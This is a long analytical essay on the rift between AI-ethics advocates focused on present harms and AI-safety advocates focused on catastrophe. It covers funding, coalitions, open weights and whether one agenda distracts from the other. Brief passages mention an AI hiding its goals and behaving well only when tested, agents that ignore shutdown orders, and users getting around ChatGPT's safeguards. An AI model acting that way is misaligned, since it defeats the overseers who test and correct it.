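It is less clear that the richer side has better access. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group focused on accountability, points to a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's program placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But such connections can become a liability when the government changes. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". Safety groups and donors have turned to elections instead. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that they had spent $48 million on the 2026 US races. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million in mid-2026.

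The best reply to the argument from power is that the richer side keeps its money even if present-harm advocates refuse to negotiate. It can then write its proposals alone, and companies can exploit the split. Present-harm advocates might do better to demand conditions, such as a joint veto over the text of a bill or a guaranteed share of the budget. But those conditions are useful only if the poorer partner can afford to leave, and an organization that depends on $500,000 grants may not be able to.

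This argument doesn't depend on bad motives. Data & Society's summary describes the safety community as working "to create a monopoly on the global discussion", which suggests an intention. At a 2023 workshop, Ahmed described the same activities more neutrally, as ways the community maintains itself, and suggested that ethics researchers could learn from its organizing. Whatever the intention, the funding figures show that one side can afford more staff and campaigns. To show that cooperation hurts the other side, someone would have to compare what that side won inside coalitions with what it won outside them.

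### Who defines safety

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who formerly ran the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in *Science* in 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar writes that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study an AI system together with the institutions around it. Hiring software might pass every laboratory test and still do harm because the employer lets it reject people without anyone reading their applications. A technical fix wouldn't help those applicants, who need a right to appeal and someone to hold responsible.

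The definition of AI safety affects which laws governments write. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill (later vetoed) about catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining safety research simply as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. That would include bias audits, but the paper finds the definition in tension with researchers' habit of describing the field's goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. Governments can also change the term, as the UK did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

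AI Now goes further and warns that some remedies for catastrophic risk would strengthen the largest firms and security agencies. Suppose a government requires a license to train a powerful model and puts a security agency in charge of testing. A large company can afford the paperwork, while a university probably can't, and secrecy rules may keep the test results from the public. People who already suffer from government surveillance would then depend for their safety on an agency they have reason to fear. Both this argument and Lazar and Nelson's are mainly about effects, so safety researchers' good intentions don't answer them.

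*Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), a report on a Stanford meeting of both camps, includes a reply from within AI safety. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang about a system that acts for a person but can measure only some of the things that person cares about. Under mild assumptions, as the system keeps improving what it measures, it drains resources from everything else, and the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics is the same if the things left out matter to different people. People whom the designers exclude therefore end up worse off than before, rather than only missing the benefits.

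A regulator with 100 staff hours a week might have a performance target that counts only tests for dangerous abilities. Each hour moved from discrimination complaints to those tests improves its score, so managers have a reason to keep moving hours until complaints get none. A safety researcher who accepts the theorem has a safety reason to include complaints in the target. But as some participants noted, the result assumes that the things people care about are independent. If every test for dangerous abilities also detected bias, the regulator would help rejected applicants without trying to. The win-win framing relies on such links, and whether they exist is a factual question that has to be answered separately for each measure.

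Two companies at the workshop had tried to involve more people in writing rules for their models. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, whose rules also differed from the developers'. Workshop participants doubted that the results were democratic, since a leading developer had run the focus groups and its researchers had turned the discussions into rules. The experiments show that outsiders can change how a model behaves, but they gave no one outside the companies a say in whether to build the model or whom to sell it to, which is closer to what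 Lazar and Nelson meant by accountability.

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* adopts Lazar and Nelson's approach as a program for AI safety. It acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds significant overlap in the outcomes people want. This answers the charge that safety researchers can't think about institutions, but it doesn't settle what happens when two remedies conflict.

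### Limits on open model weights

Restrictions on releasing model weights are a good example of such a conflict. A law might forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A company that keeps such a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain a copy to remove the refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The law would therefore reduce misuse, at least until a developer in another country published a comparable model.

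The same law makes outside scrutiny harder. A researcher who studies bias through a company's interface sees only the answers, and the company can change the model between two tests or cut off access. With the model's weights, the researcher can rerun the same version and look inside it. At the Stanford workshop, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI raised a related problem with reward models, which companies commonly use to tune chatbots by predicting which answers people will approve of. Most reward models are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whose preferences they reflect.

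Control also becomes more concentrated. A hospital or newspaper that could have run its own copy has to rent access from a few companies, which set the price and decide which uses to allow. Some critics suspect that large firms support such limits to hold back competitors. Even if that is true, the firms might still be right about biological weapons, and they would gain the same market power if their concern were sincere.

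Present-harm advocates don't all have the same interest in restricting model releases. Someone whose classmates made sexual deepfakes of her with a downloaded image model may want tighter limits, because no company was in a position to refuse the request. A researcher auditing that model for racial bias may want its weights to stay public.

Defenders of limits have a good answer to the objection about scrutiny. The law could restrict only models that fail a specific weapons test, leaving most weights open, and require companies to give independent researchers stable access to the restricted models. That would preserve much of the research, although someone would still have to decide who counts as independent. Researcher access would do much less about concentration, because others, such as hospitals, would still have no right to run the restricted models. The two agendas may conflict on that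 point, and how worthwhile the limits are depends on how much a restricted model adds to what an attacker could already do.

### AlgorithmWatch's narrower objection

Some advocates in this camp acknowledge long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out AlgorithmWatch's position that these risks deserve serious attention but that AGI should not be the sole focus. They accept that future people matter and that work on present accountability and long-term safety could in theory inform each other.

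They object to longtermists ranking problems by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a 1% chance of it counts as losing 10 billion lives, more than everyone alive today, and no amount of discrimination can outweigh that. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives are at odds because "one framework is designed to override the other". Berger's account of how Coefficient Giving first became interested in AI safety fits their description. He told Smith that it seemed "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and that this justified the attention.

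Loi and colleagues also object that the probabilities are experts' personal judgments, not observed frequencies. They add that such calculations may leave out slow routes to disaster, in which rights violations weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a larger threat. If so, present harms are a cause of catastrophic risk, an argument for common ground that few synergy maps include.

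Some of Loi and colleagues' other claims are weaker. They write that longtermist ethics "conveniently" focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models. But Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, prioritizes speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, all of which could cost companies a great deal. They also say that talk of future disasters redirects attention from present harms, a claim researchers have tested in experiments.

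The strongest reply to AlgorithmWatch is that the case for worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on counting people not yet born. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Coefficient Giving justifies its recent expansion largely by the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, when most of the victims of a catastrophe would be people living today. This reply doesn't make the 1% any less uncertain, but governments also have to guess when they prepare for a new pandemic. Loi and colleagues are willing to use forecasting methods, provided that the analysis still accounts for justice and autonomy. They hold that a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so better forecasts alone wouldn't settle the dispute.

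## Why some people focused on catastrophic risk reject it too

Critics concerned with catastrophic risk mostly accept that present harms are real. They object to combining the two causes because they expect any shared law, budget or campaign to focus mainly on present harms, which they consider the smaller danger.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the conflict as a safety researcher sees it. He expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to almost never complained about ethicists' work, only about their insistence that talk of AI safety was harmful and should stop. Häggström says his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, and his evidence comes from his reading and conversations. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later counted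 papers and found a similar imbalance, with ethics papers more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field.

Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow AI down. Any two of the three camps can team up against the third. In a 2023 debate, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Émile Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists because of their shared intellectual roots. Häggström wants the ethics and safety camps to unite against accelerationism. Those who reject this alliance share his view of the danger but doubt that uniting would reduce it.

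### Why equal treatment is also a choice

If AI might kill everyone, giving both agendas equal weight means accepting more of that risk than necessary. Bristow and colleagues report a worry among safety researchers that fixing only today's algorithmic harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further, writing that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity" in *Keep the Coalition Large*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that East and West each saw the other as a terrible threat during the Cold War, but cooperated to prevent nuclear war because they treated it as different in kind.

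A calculation with invented figures illustrates the argument. Suppose a regulator has ten inspectors and the chance of extinction from AI is 1%. Each inspector who works on dangerous models lowers that chance by 0.001 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80,000 lives on average. An inspector who works on biased hiring software instead gets 500 applicants a fair hearing. Splitting the inspectors evenly would save 400,000 fewer lives on average than assigning all ten to dangerous models.

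The weak point is the 0.001, because even people who agree on the 1% can't measure how much one inspector changes it. The tenth inspector probably achieves less than the first, and if the tests don't work, the true figure is zero. Loi and colleagues' objections also apply, since the 1% is a personal judgment and the calculation leaves out justice. Philosophers raise another problem, which they call fanaticism. If a large enough disaster can outweigh any improbability, whoever imagines the worst disaster decides how the money is spent. That objection is much weaker against a 1% chance than against a one-in-a-billion chance.

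Häggström thinks much depends on whether the risk is real. If the ethicist Meredith Whittaker is right to call it a "ghost story", the money should go elsewhere. He argues that it is real because people can fairly soon build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and because that machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its makers take great care. He admits that nobody has proved the second premise, but thinks the support for it is too strong to ignore. He also advises safety researchers to talk less about vast numbers of future people, because it may lead ethicists to conclude that the danger isn't urgent.

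Someone can rank extinction first without ignoring other harms. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but added that people need to confront bias urgently. Häggström complains that Gebru and Torres left out that addition by cutting the last 14 words of Hinton's quote.

### What extra aims cost a law or a campaign

MIRI has less room to compromise than most advocacy groups because it has said that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to carry out that shutdown. It contrasted this goal with the way policymakers usually build coalitions, by giving a little on one issue to gain something on another.

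Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want as many allies as possible. They welcome people with any view on AI art, drone warfare or AI in schools, as long as they oppose rogue superintelligence. They reject a list of other demands that everyone has to accept, because they think it would make the coalition fall apart. They encourage people who care about other AI issues to work on them separately. Their proposal resembles Stix and Maas's incompletely theorized agreement, since members can disagree about nearly everything else, but it rules out adding present harms to the shared demand.

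Others worry that a campaign will weaken its message to seem respectable. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) explains the thinking behind a plan that Gabriel Alfour devised for ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk from superintelligence. Alfour argues that most policymakers have never heard of that risk, so advocates should tell them about it instead of worrying about how respectable it sounds. The same reasoning counts against joint campaigns that talk to lawmakers only about deepfakes and job losses, since those lawmakers still won't have heard about extinction risk.

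In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht predicted that a popular AI safety movement would drift toward causes that attract more people, such as discrimination, the environment and hostility to technology companies. He gave two reasons why AI safety is especially prone to this. The first is that useful policies change as the technology does, so a movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. The second is that supporters are likely to turn to causes where they can see results. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and check whether deaths are falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

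By mid-2026, Leicht had a possible example of an alliance keeping safety groups from securing stronger federal rules. *The Flood* describes a draft federal bill that offered stronger rules for the most capable models in exchange for displacing state laws (preemption). Safety groups had earlier joined unions, child-safety groups and populists to defend those state laws, and Leicht thinks most of these allies would never accept such a trade. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. But Leicht also thinks that the bill would probably have failed anyway and that the groups expected a better offer later, so the episode is weak evidence that the alliance prevented the law.

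In the invented figures for an incident-reporting law, the catastrophic-risk side gets 4 points from a law that lists only mass-casualty events, and 2.5 from one that also lists present harms but has the same ten staff. If the narrow law has a 30% chance of passing, it is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points on average. The broad law is worth more only if allies raise its chance of passing above 1.2 ÷ 2.5 = 48%. With twenty staff, the broad law would also be worth 4 points, and any chance of passing above 30% would justify supporting it. The strength of the dilution argument therefore depends on how many votes the allies bring and whether the legislature funds the extra staff.

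### When "safety" means the cheaper kind

Companies and governments might also respond to a demand for "safety" by doing whatever is easiest. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that institutions make low-effort gestures toward safety, stressing trust or narrow risks while sidelining catastrophic ones. For example, a company could publish tests in which its chatbot never uses a racial slur but never test whether its agents obey an order to shut down, so customers would see a safety report while the larger danger grew.

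A shared vocabulary makes priority conflicts easier to hide. According to *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, people who build large alliances often persuade others to merge concepts that ought to stay separate, such as technical safety, security and existential safety. The post calls these "conflationary alliances". If every member of a coalition demands "safety", a company can choose which meaning to satisfy. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, which criticizes the catastrophic-risk camp, says the camp has already lost control of the name "AI safety". People worried about extinction used it for their cause until groups with smaller concerns adopted it.

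Passing ordinary tests may also reveal little about the larger danger. Häggström discusses the possibility that an AI hides its real goals until it is strong enough to act on them, and he considers this a growing obstacle to evaluating the most capable models. Simple hiring software that ranks women lower will also do so in a test, but a system that behaves well only when it detects a test could get a perfect score and still be dangerous.

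The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, drew a more hopeful conclusion from ChatGPT's early failures. Within two weeks of its launch in 2022, users had found ways around its safeguards against drug recipes and racist slurs. Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them face the same problem, because the leading companies don't know how to control their models. On this view, failing a bias test is useful evidence about whether a company can control its model, even if passing one isn't.

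There is little evidence that one kind of safety has displaced the other. The forum post on safety washing cites the Paris AI summit of February 2025. But Fortune (2025) reports that US Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation there, and that neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's declaration on responsible AI. That looks more like a general retreat from regulation than a choice to prioritize present harms over catastrophic ones.

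### Partisan fights over bias

In the US, a joint cause can also expose technical safety work to political attacks on diversity policies. In early March 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a revised research agreement to the partners of the US AI Safety Institute. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told these scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, after the Trump administration made "ideological bias" a focus of its AI policy. Scientists who studied loss of control therefore had to remove their field's name from their objectives, as did those who studied discrimination.

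In July 2025, President Trump barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias (Michigan Public, 2025). The order counted diversity, equity and inclusion as such bias and called it part of "an existential threat to reliable AI". The White House also planned to remove references to diversity from federal AI safety guidelines.

Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* says some people had come to think that "AI safety" included emotional harm, which the Center describes as a highly partisan issue. It sees this as part of the background to the UK institute's change of name. *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth but keeps tweeting about zoning reform, which makes people wonder whether the asteroid is real. The post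 is about opinions on unrelated subjects, such as housing and immigration, but it draws a wider lesson from climate activists, who it argues took up many other causes and so confirmed skeptical Republicans' suspicion that climate policy was part of a left-wing package. One commenter found this too simple, noting that supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK are about evenly divided on climate action.

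Separating from work on bias probably would not have protected American safety researchers. NIST's instruction removed "AI safety" itself, and the administration has also attacked effective altruists for promoting AI "doom", a complaint unrelated to discrimination. The government's safety center has also faced political pressure since then. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at the center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. The UK institute is better evidence for the argument for separation, because it gave up its work on bias and survived.

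### The case for having allies anyway

People who favor alliances answer that a narrow coalition may be too weak to pass anything. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger constituencies. The article cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Leicht fears that a broad movement would push extinction out of the final law, but a concern the public ranks last may need a coalition to get into the bill.

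Philip Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues likewise conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. Concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health, a pattern they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, so their conclusion is not fully independent of the poll. Raising concern is also not enough, because, as Leicht points out, politicians can answer a general demand for AI regulation with rules that do little about catastrophic risk, and someone recruited through worries about jobs might be satisfied with a law about jobs.

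A London march in February 2026 was a small practical test of cooperation. PauseAI, which wants a pause in frontier AI development, organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on present harms. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success of coalition building and says that about 300 people took part, with the two groups equally represented. An earlier PauseAI protest had drawn only a few dozen, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. If half the marchers came with PauseAI, it brought about 150 people, more than attended the earlier protest. Working with Pull the Plug doesn't seem to have driven PauseAI's supporters away, although public interest in AI may have grown in the meantime. But getting people to march together is easier than getting them to agree on a bill. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion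 between striking Hollywood writers, towns protesting data centers and researchers who write about the singularity.

Trust is another reason to include people whom AI already harms. McCoy says community organizers put the people being harmed at the center because they will fight the hardest. *The AI safety movement needs normies* lists content moderators in Nairobi and women humiliated by sexual deepfakes among the people least represented in AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a program for people who make videos about AI safety, doubts that the field can find solutions that benefit such people without including them. The safety researcher Daniel Filan also sees a problem, remarking that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

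Like Loi and colleagues, some people who fear extinction think that present abuses of power could lead to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post expects AI to kill everyone, most likely after giving a few people dictatorial power. On that view, a campaign against surveillance is part of the effort to prevent extinction.

Leicht instead proposes separate organizations, each with a narrow issue and a constituency it can credibly represent. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups could help safety advocates in particular policy fights without a common platform. This would limit the risk that one cause takes over the other, but the groups would still have to decide what to do when a bill helps only one of them.

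### Where the two critiques agree and conflict

Critics from both camps think a shared label lets the stronger partner decide what "safety" means. Many of them also distrust AI companies that adopt the language of safety.

The two groups of critics disagree about which side is the stronger partner. Critics focused on present harms fear that a rich, well-connected safety community could write the proposals and present them as everyone's. Leicht fears that popular causes such as fighting discrimination will take over a movement that safety advocates started. Both fears can be justified, because the safety side has more private money while many voters care more about harms that affect their own lives. Present-harm advocates have more to fear from private negotiations, where staff and access matter most, while a mass movement is riskier for catastrophic-risk advocates because influence there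 depends mostly on the number of supporters.

Each side's remedy can also bring about what the other fears. A safety group that wants to stay out of partisan fights may stop talking about bias and describe its work as national security. AI Now, which warns against giving security agencies more control over AI, would take this as confirmation that safety advocates are unreliable partners. If present-harm advocates respond by insisting that every safety bill also cover discrimination, they create the package deal that Yudkowsky and Soares expect will destroy the coalition.

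Better estimates of the risk would settle only part of this disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares treat human survival as different in kind from other political aims and refuse to bundle it with them. Loi and colleagues take a similar stand on basic rights. People with these two views could vote for the same bill, but if the budget covered only half of it, neither side would accept the other's reason for choosing which half to keep.

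## Whether attention to one set of harms takes it from the other

The distraction argument is that concern about catastrophic AI risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. It predates ChatGPT. Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, wrote that AI researchers and journalists often made it about superintelligence. It became much more common in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

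The argument is that with less talk of catastrophe, present harms would have received more attention or more of another resource. This requires that both agendas draw on the same supply, that the supply doesn't grow to meet the extra demand, and that whatever the catastrophic-risk agenda gave up would go to present harms instead of an unrelated subject. Whether these conditions hold depends on the resource.

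| Resource | Who divides it | Can the total grow within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Each person | Yes, since someone can worry more about both |
| News coverage | Editors | Coverage of AI can grow at the expense of other subjects, but a front page has limited room |
| Lawmakers' time | Committee chairs and party leaders | Very little |
| Research talent | Researchers and their employers | Slowly, because training takes years |
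| Private money | Donors | Yes, though many donors give only to one cause |
| Public money | Legislatures and agencies | Rarely, once a budget has passed |

### Public concern

The best evidence is about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 4,800 Americans.

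Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories differed in content but not in tone. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present threats such as discrimination or misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

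| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
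| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after adjustment for multiple testing.*

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in Study 1, more capable of causing immediate harm too. In every group in Study 3, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

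The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (its adjusted p-value was 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). Study 3 is more reliable here because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The 95% interval calculated from its published p-value is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small drop but not one of 0.42. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether the drop was specific to them.

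Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That is a fair summary, but the experiments test only one version of the argument. Each participant read five short items once and answered straight away, so the results don't show what months of such stories would do. None of the studies sampled officials as a group or asked anyone to divide a budget.

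Another limitation is that the main comparison is between people who read about extinction and a control group that read nothing. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. To measure the effect of that replacement, researchers would have to compare readers of the two stories. The ratings are also a poor guide to priorities. Participants gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for impact, although one category includes human extinction. The earlier studies also asked participants to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. It also doesn't test whether stories about present harms make people less concerned about extinction, a possibility that worries many people on the catastrophic-risk side.

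The study prompted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, to say publicly that he had been wrong to fear that attention to one set of harms would distract from the other. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and thought the fear had not come true for either. In his view, the two coalitions have benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they have mostly been unwilling to work together.

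### News coverage

Counts of news stories give little evidence that coverage of extinction has crowded out coverage of other AI harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the negative effects of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported such effects, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, compared with 13.0% for discrimination and bias, 13.6% for privacy and about 25% for economic risks.

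These figures are approximate because the model's categories often differed from the human coders' and the researchers couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. They also counted chatbots' advice on building biological weapons under "content safety", so the catastrophic-risk agenda as a whole received somewhat more than 7.24%. More importantly, finding out whether coverage of bias fell in the spring of 2023, when extinction was often in the news, would take a monthly count rather than a total for nearly three years.

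Some media coverage doesn't clearly serve either agenda. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that reporting focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release, and that unexplained references to "AI risks" became more common. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasize tangible harms to society more than researchers do. Krakovna wanted more work on advanced AI, but she wrote in 2018 that most articles about it were alarmist and that she would be happy if the media stopped covering superintelligence.

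### Lawmakers' time

A committee can cover far fewer topics than a newspaper because its hearing time is limited. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They lasted about 15 hours in total, an average of two and a half hours each. One dealt with journalism and another with election deepfakes. At a third, the witnesses were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two scientists known for warning about catastrophe, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The subcommittee could not also use that time to question someone affected by present harms, such as a rejected job applicant.

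Leach agrees with the distraction argument that the hearings obscured existing harms, including discrimination and environmental damage, but mostly blames claims that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that the US had to stay ahead of China. Witnesses from the technology industry, who were in the majority, made these claims, and senators repeated them. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but dismissed a pause in development as something that wouldn't happen. Talk of catastrophe therefore took up some of the senators' time without winning a pause, the strongest measure its advocates wanted. Leach identified themes but didn't time them, so the study doesn't show how much time each kind of harm received.

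Over several years, lawmakers can make more time for AI. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared debates in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024. Attention to AI rose considerably in all four, especially to ethics and regulation after ChatGPT appeared. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS (a German institute unconnected with the Center for AI Safety), summarizes a study of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. The Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. If the wave of extinction warnings in 2023 had pushed present harms aside there, those narratives would probably have changed more.

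Extinction risk doesn't seem to dominate discussion of AI in the US Congress either. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post, used one language model to search for every current member's public statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and several talked only about losing a race with China. The search found no substantial statements on AI from 151 members. The scores are noisy, and politicians don't always vote the way they talk, but competition with China seems to get more of Congress's attention than either agenda.

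Present harms also compete with each other for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and income made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, compared with 19.5% for employers' control over workers. When they discussed regulation, they talked most about copyright and the media (36.1%), ahead of software that manages staff. These figures cover only speeches about work, so they don't measure how much time went to catastrophic risk. But copyright may have taken more time away from issues like the intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers than extinction risk did.

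Baroness Cass said in a House of Lords debate in January 2026 that she shared a colleague's concern about chatbots' effects on children but was "even more worried" about superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). That ranking would matter if she could support only one bill.

### Money and researchers

Krakovna thought the two fields hardly competed for funding, because donors who cared about advanced AI were unlikely to pay for work that applied only to current systems. She described their budgets as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

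Scott Alexander developed this point in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, a 2021 reply to the economist Daron Acemoglu. He noted that hardly anyone says people should stop worrying about nuclear war and worry about today's smaller wars instead. He explained this with two terms from economics. Two worries are complements if alarm about one makes people more receptive to the other, as with police brutality and faked evidence. They are substitutes if more worry about one means less about the other. Many pairs, such as obstruction in Congress and new COVID variants, are neither. Alexander struggled to think of true substitutes and doubted that short-term and long-term AI risk would be the only pair.

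He made an exception for earmarked money. If a charity can spend only on disability, any money it puts into research into cures can't go to social support. But he argued that donors to AI safety weren't in that position. If the Long-Term Future Fund stopped paying for AI research, it would probably fund work on pandemics or nuclear war instead, not algorithmic bias.

This is a good answer for private donors, but it is weaker elsewhere. People may avoid attacking other causes out of courtesy, as Alexander suggested, so the lack of complaints doesn't prove a lack of competition. In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, he called the two concerns "naturally aligned" but admitted that he tended to put down much of the research on present-day risks. Governments have since created the kind of funder that his exception describes. The UK's AI Security Institute has an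 AI budget that it could spend on either agenda, and it has given up its work on bias.

There is less evidence about whether the two fields compete for talent. Krakovna called the "brain drain" into work on advanced AI negligible, partly because the fields attract people with different motives. But the AI safety field was tiny then and has far more money now. To update her estimate, someone would have to ask new safety researchers what they would otherwise be doing.

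In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the catastrophic-risk side, looked for signs that attention to catastrophic risk was distracting from present harms. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and made a comparison with environmentalism. After AI extinction risk entered the news that spring, interest in most present-harm researchers and organizations held steady or grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. The UK's AI Safety Summit fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk.

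Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak, and all of it is now three years old. A statistical model of the search data showed mostly negligible effects, but that result depends on the assumption that no hidden cause was driving interest in both subjects. Grants rose, but they might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

### Other meanings of "distraction"

Some critics propose a different mechanism, in which companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this version as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that discussing existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws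 about future systems. The second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

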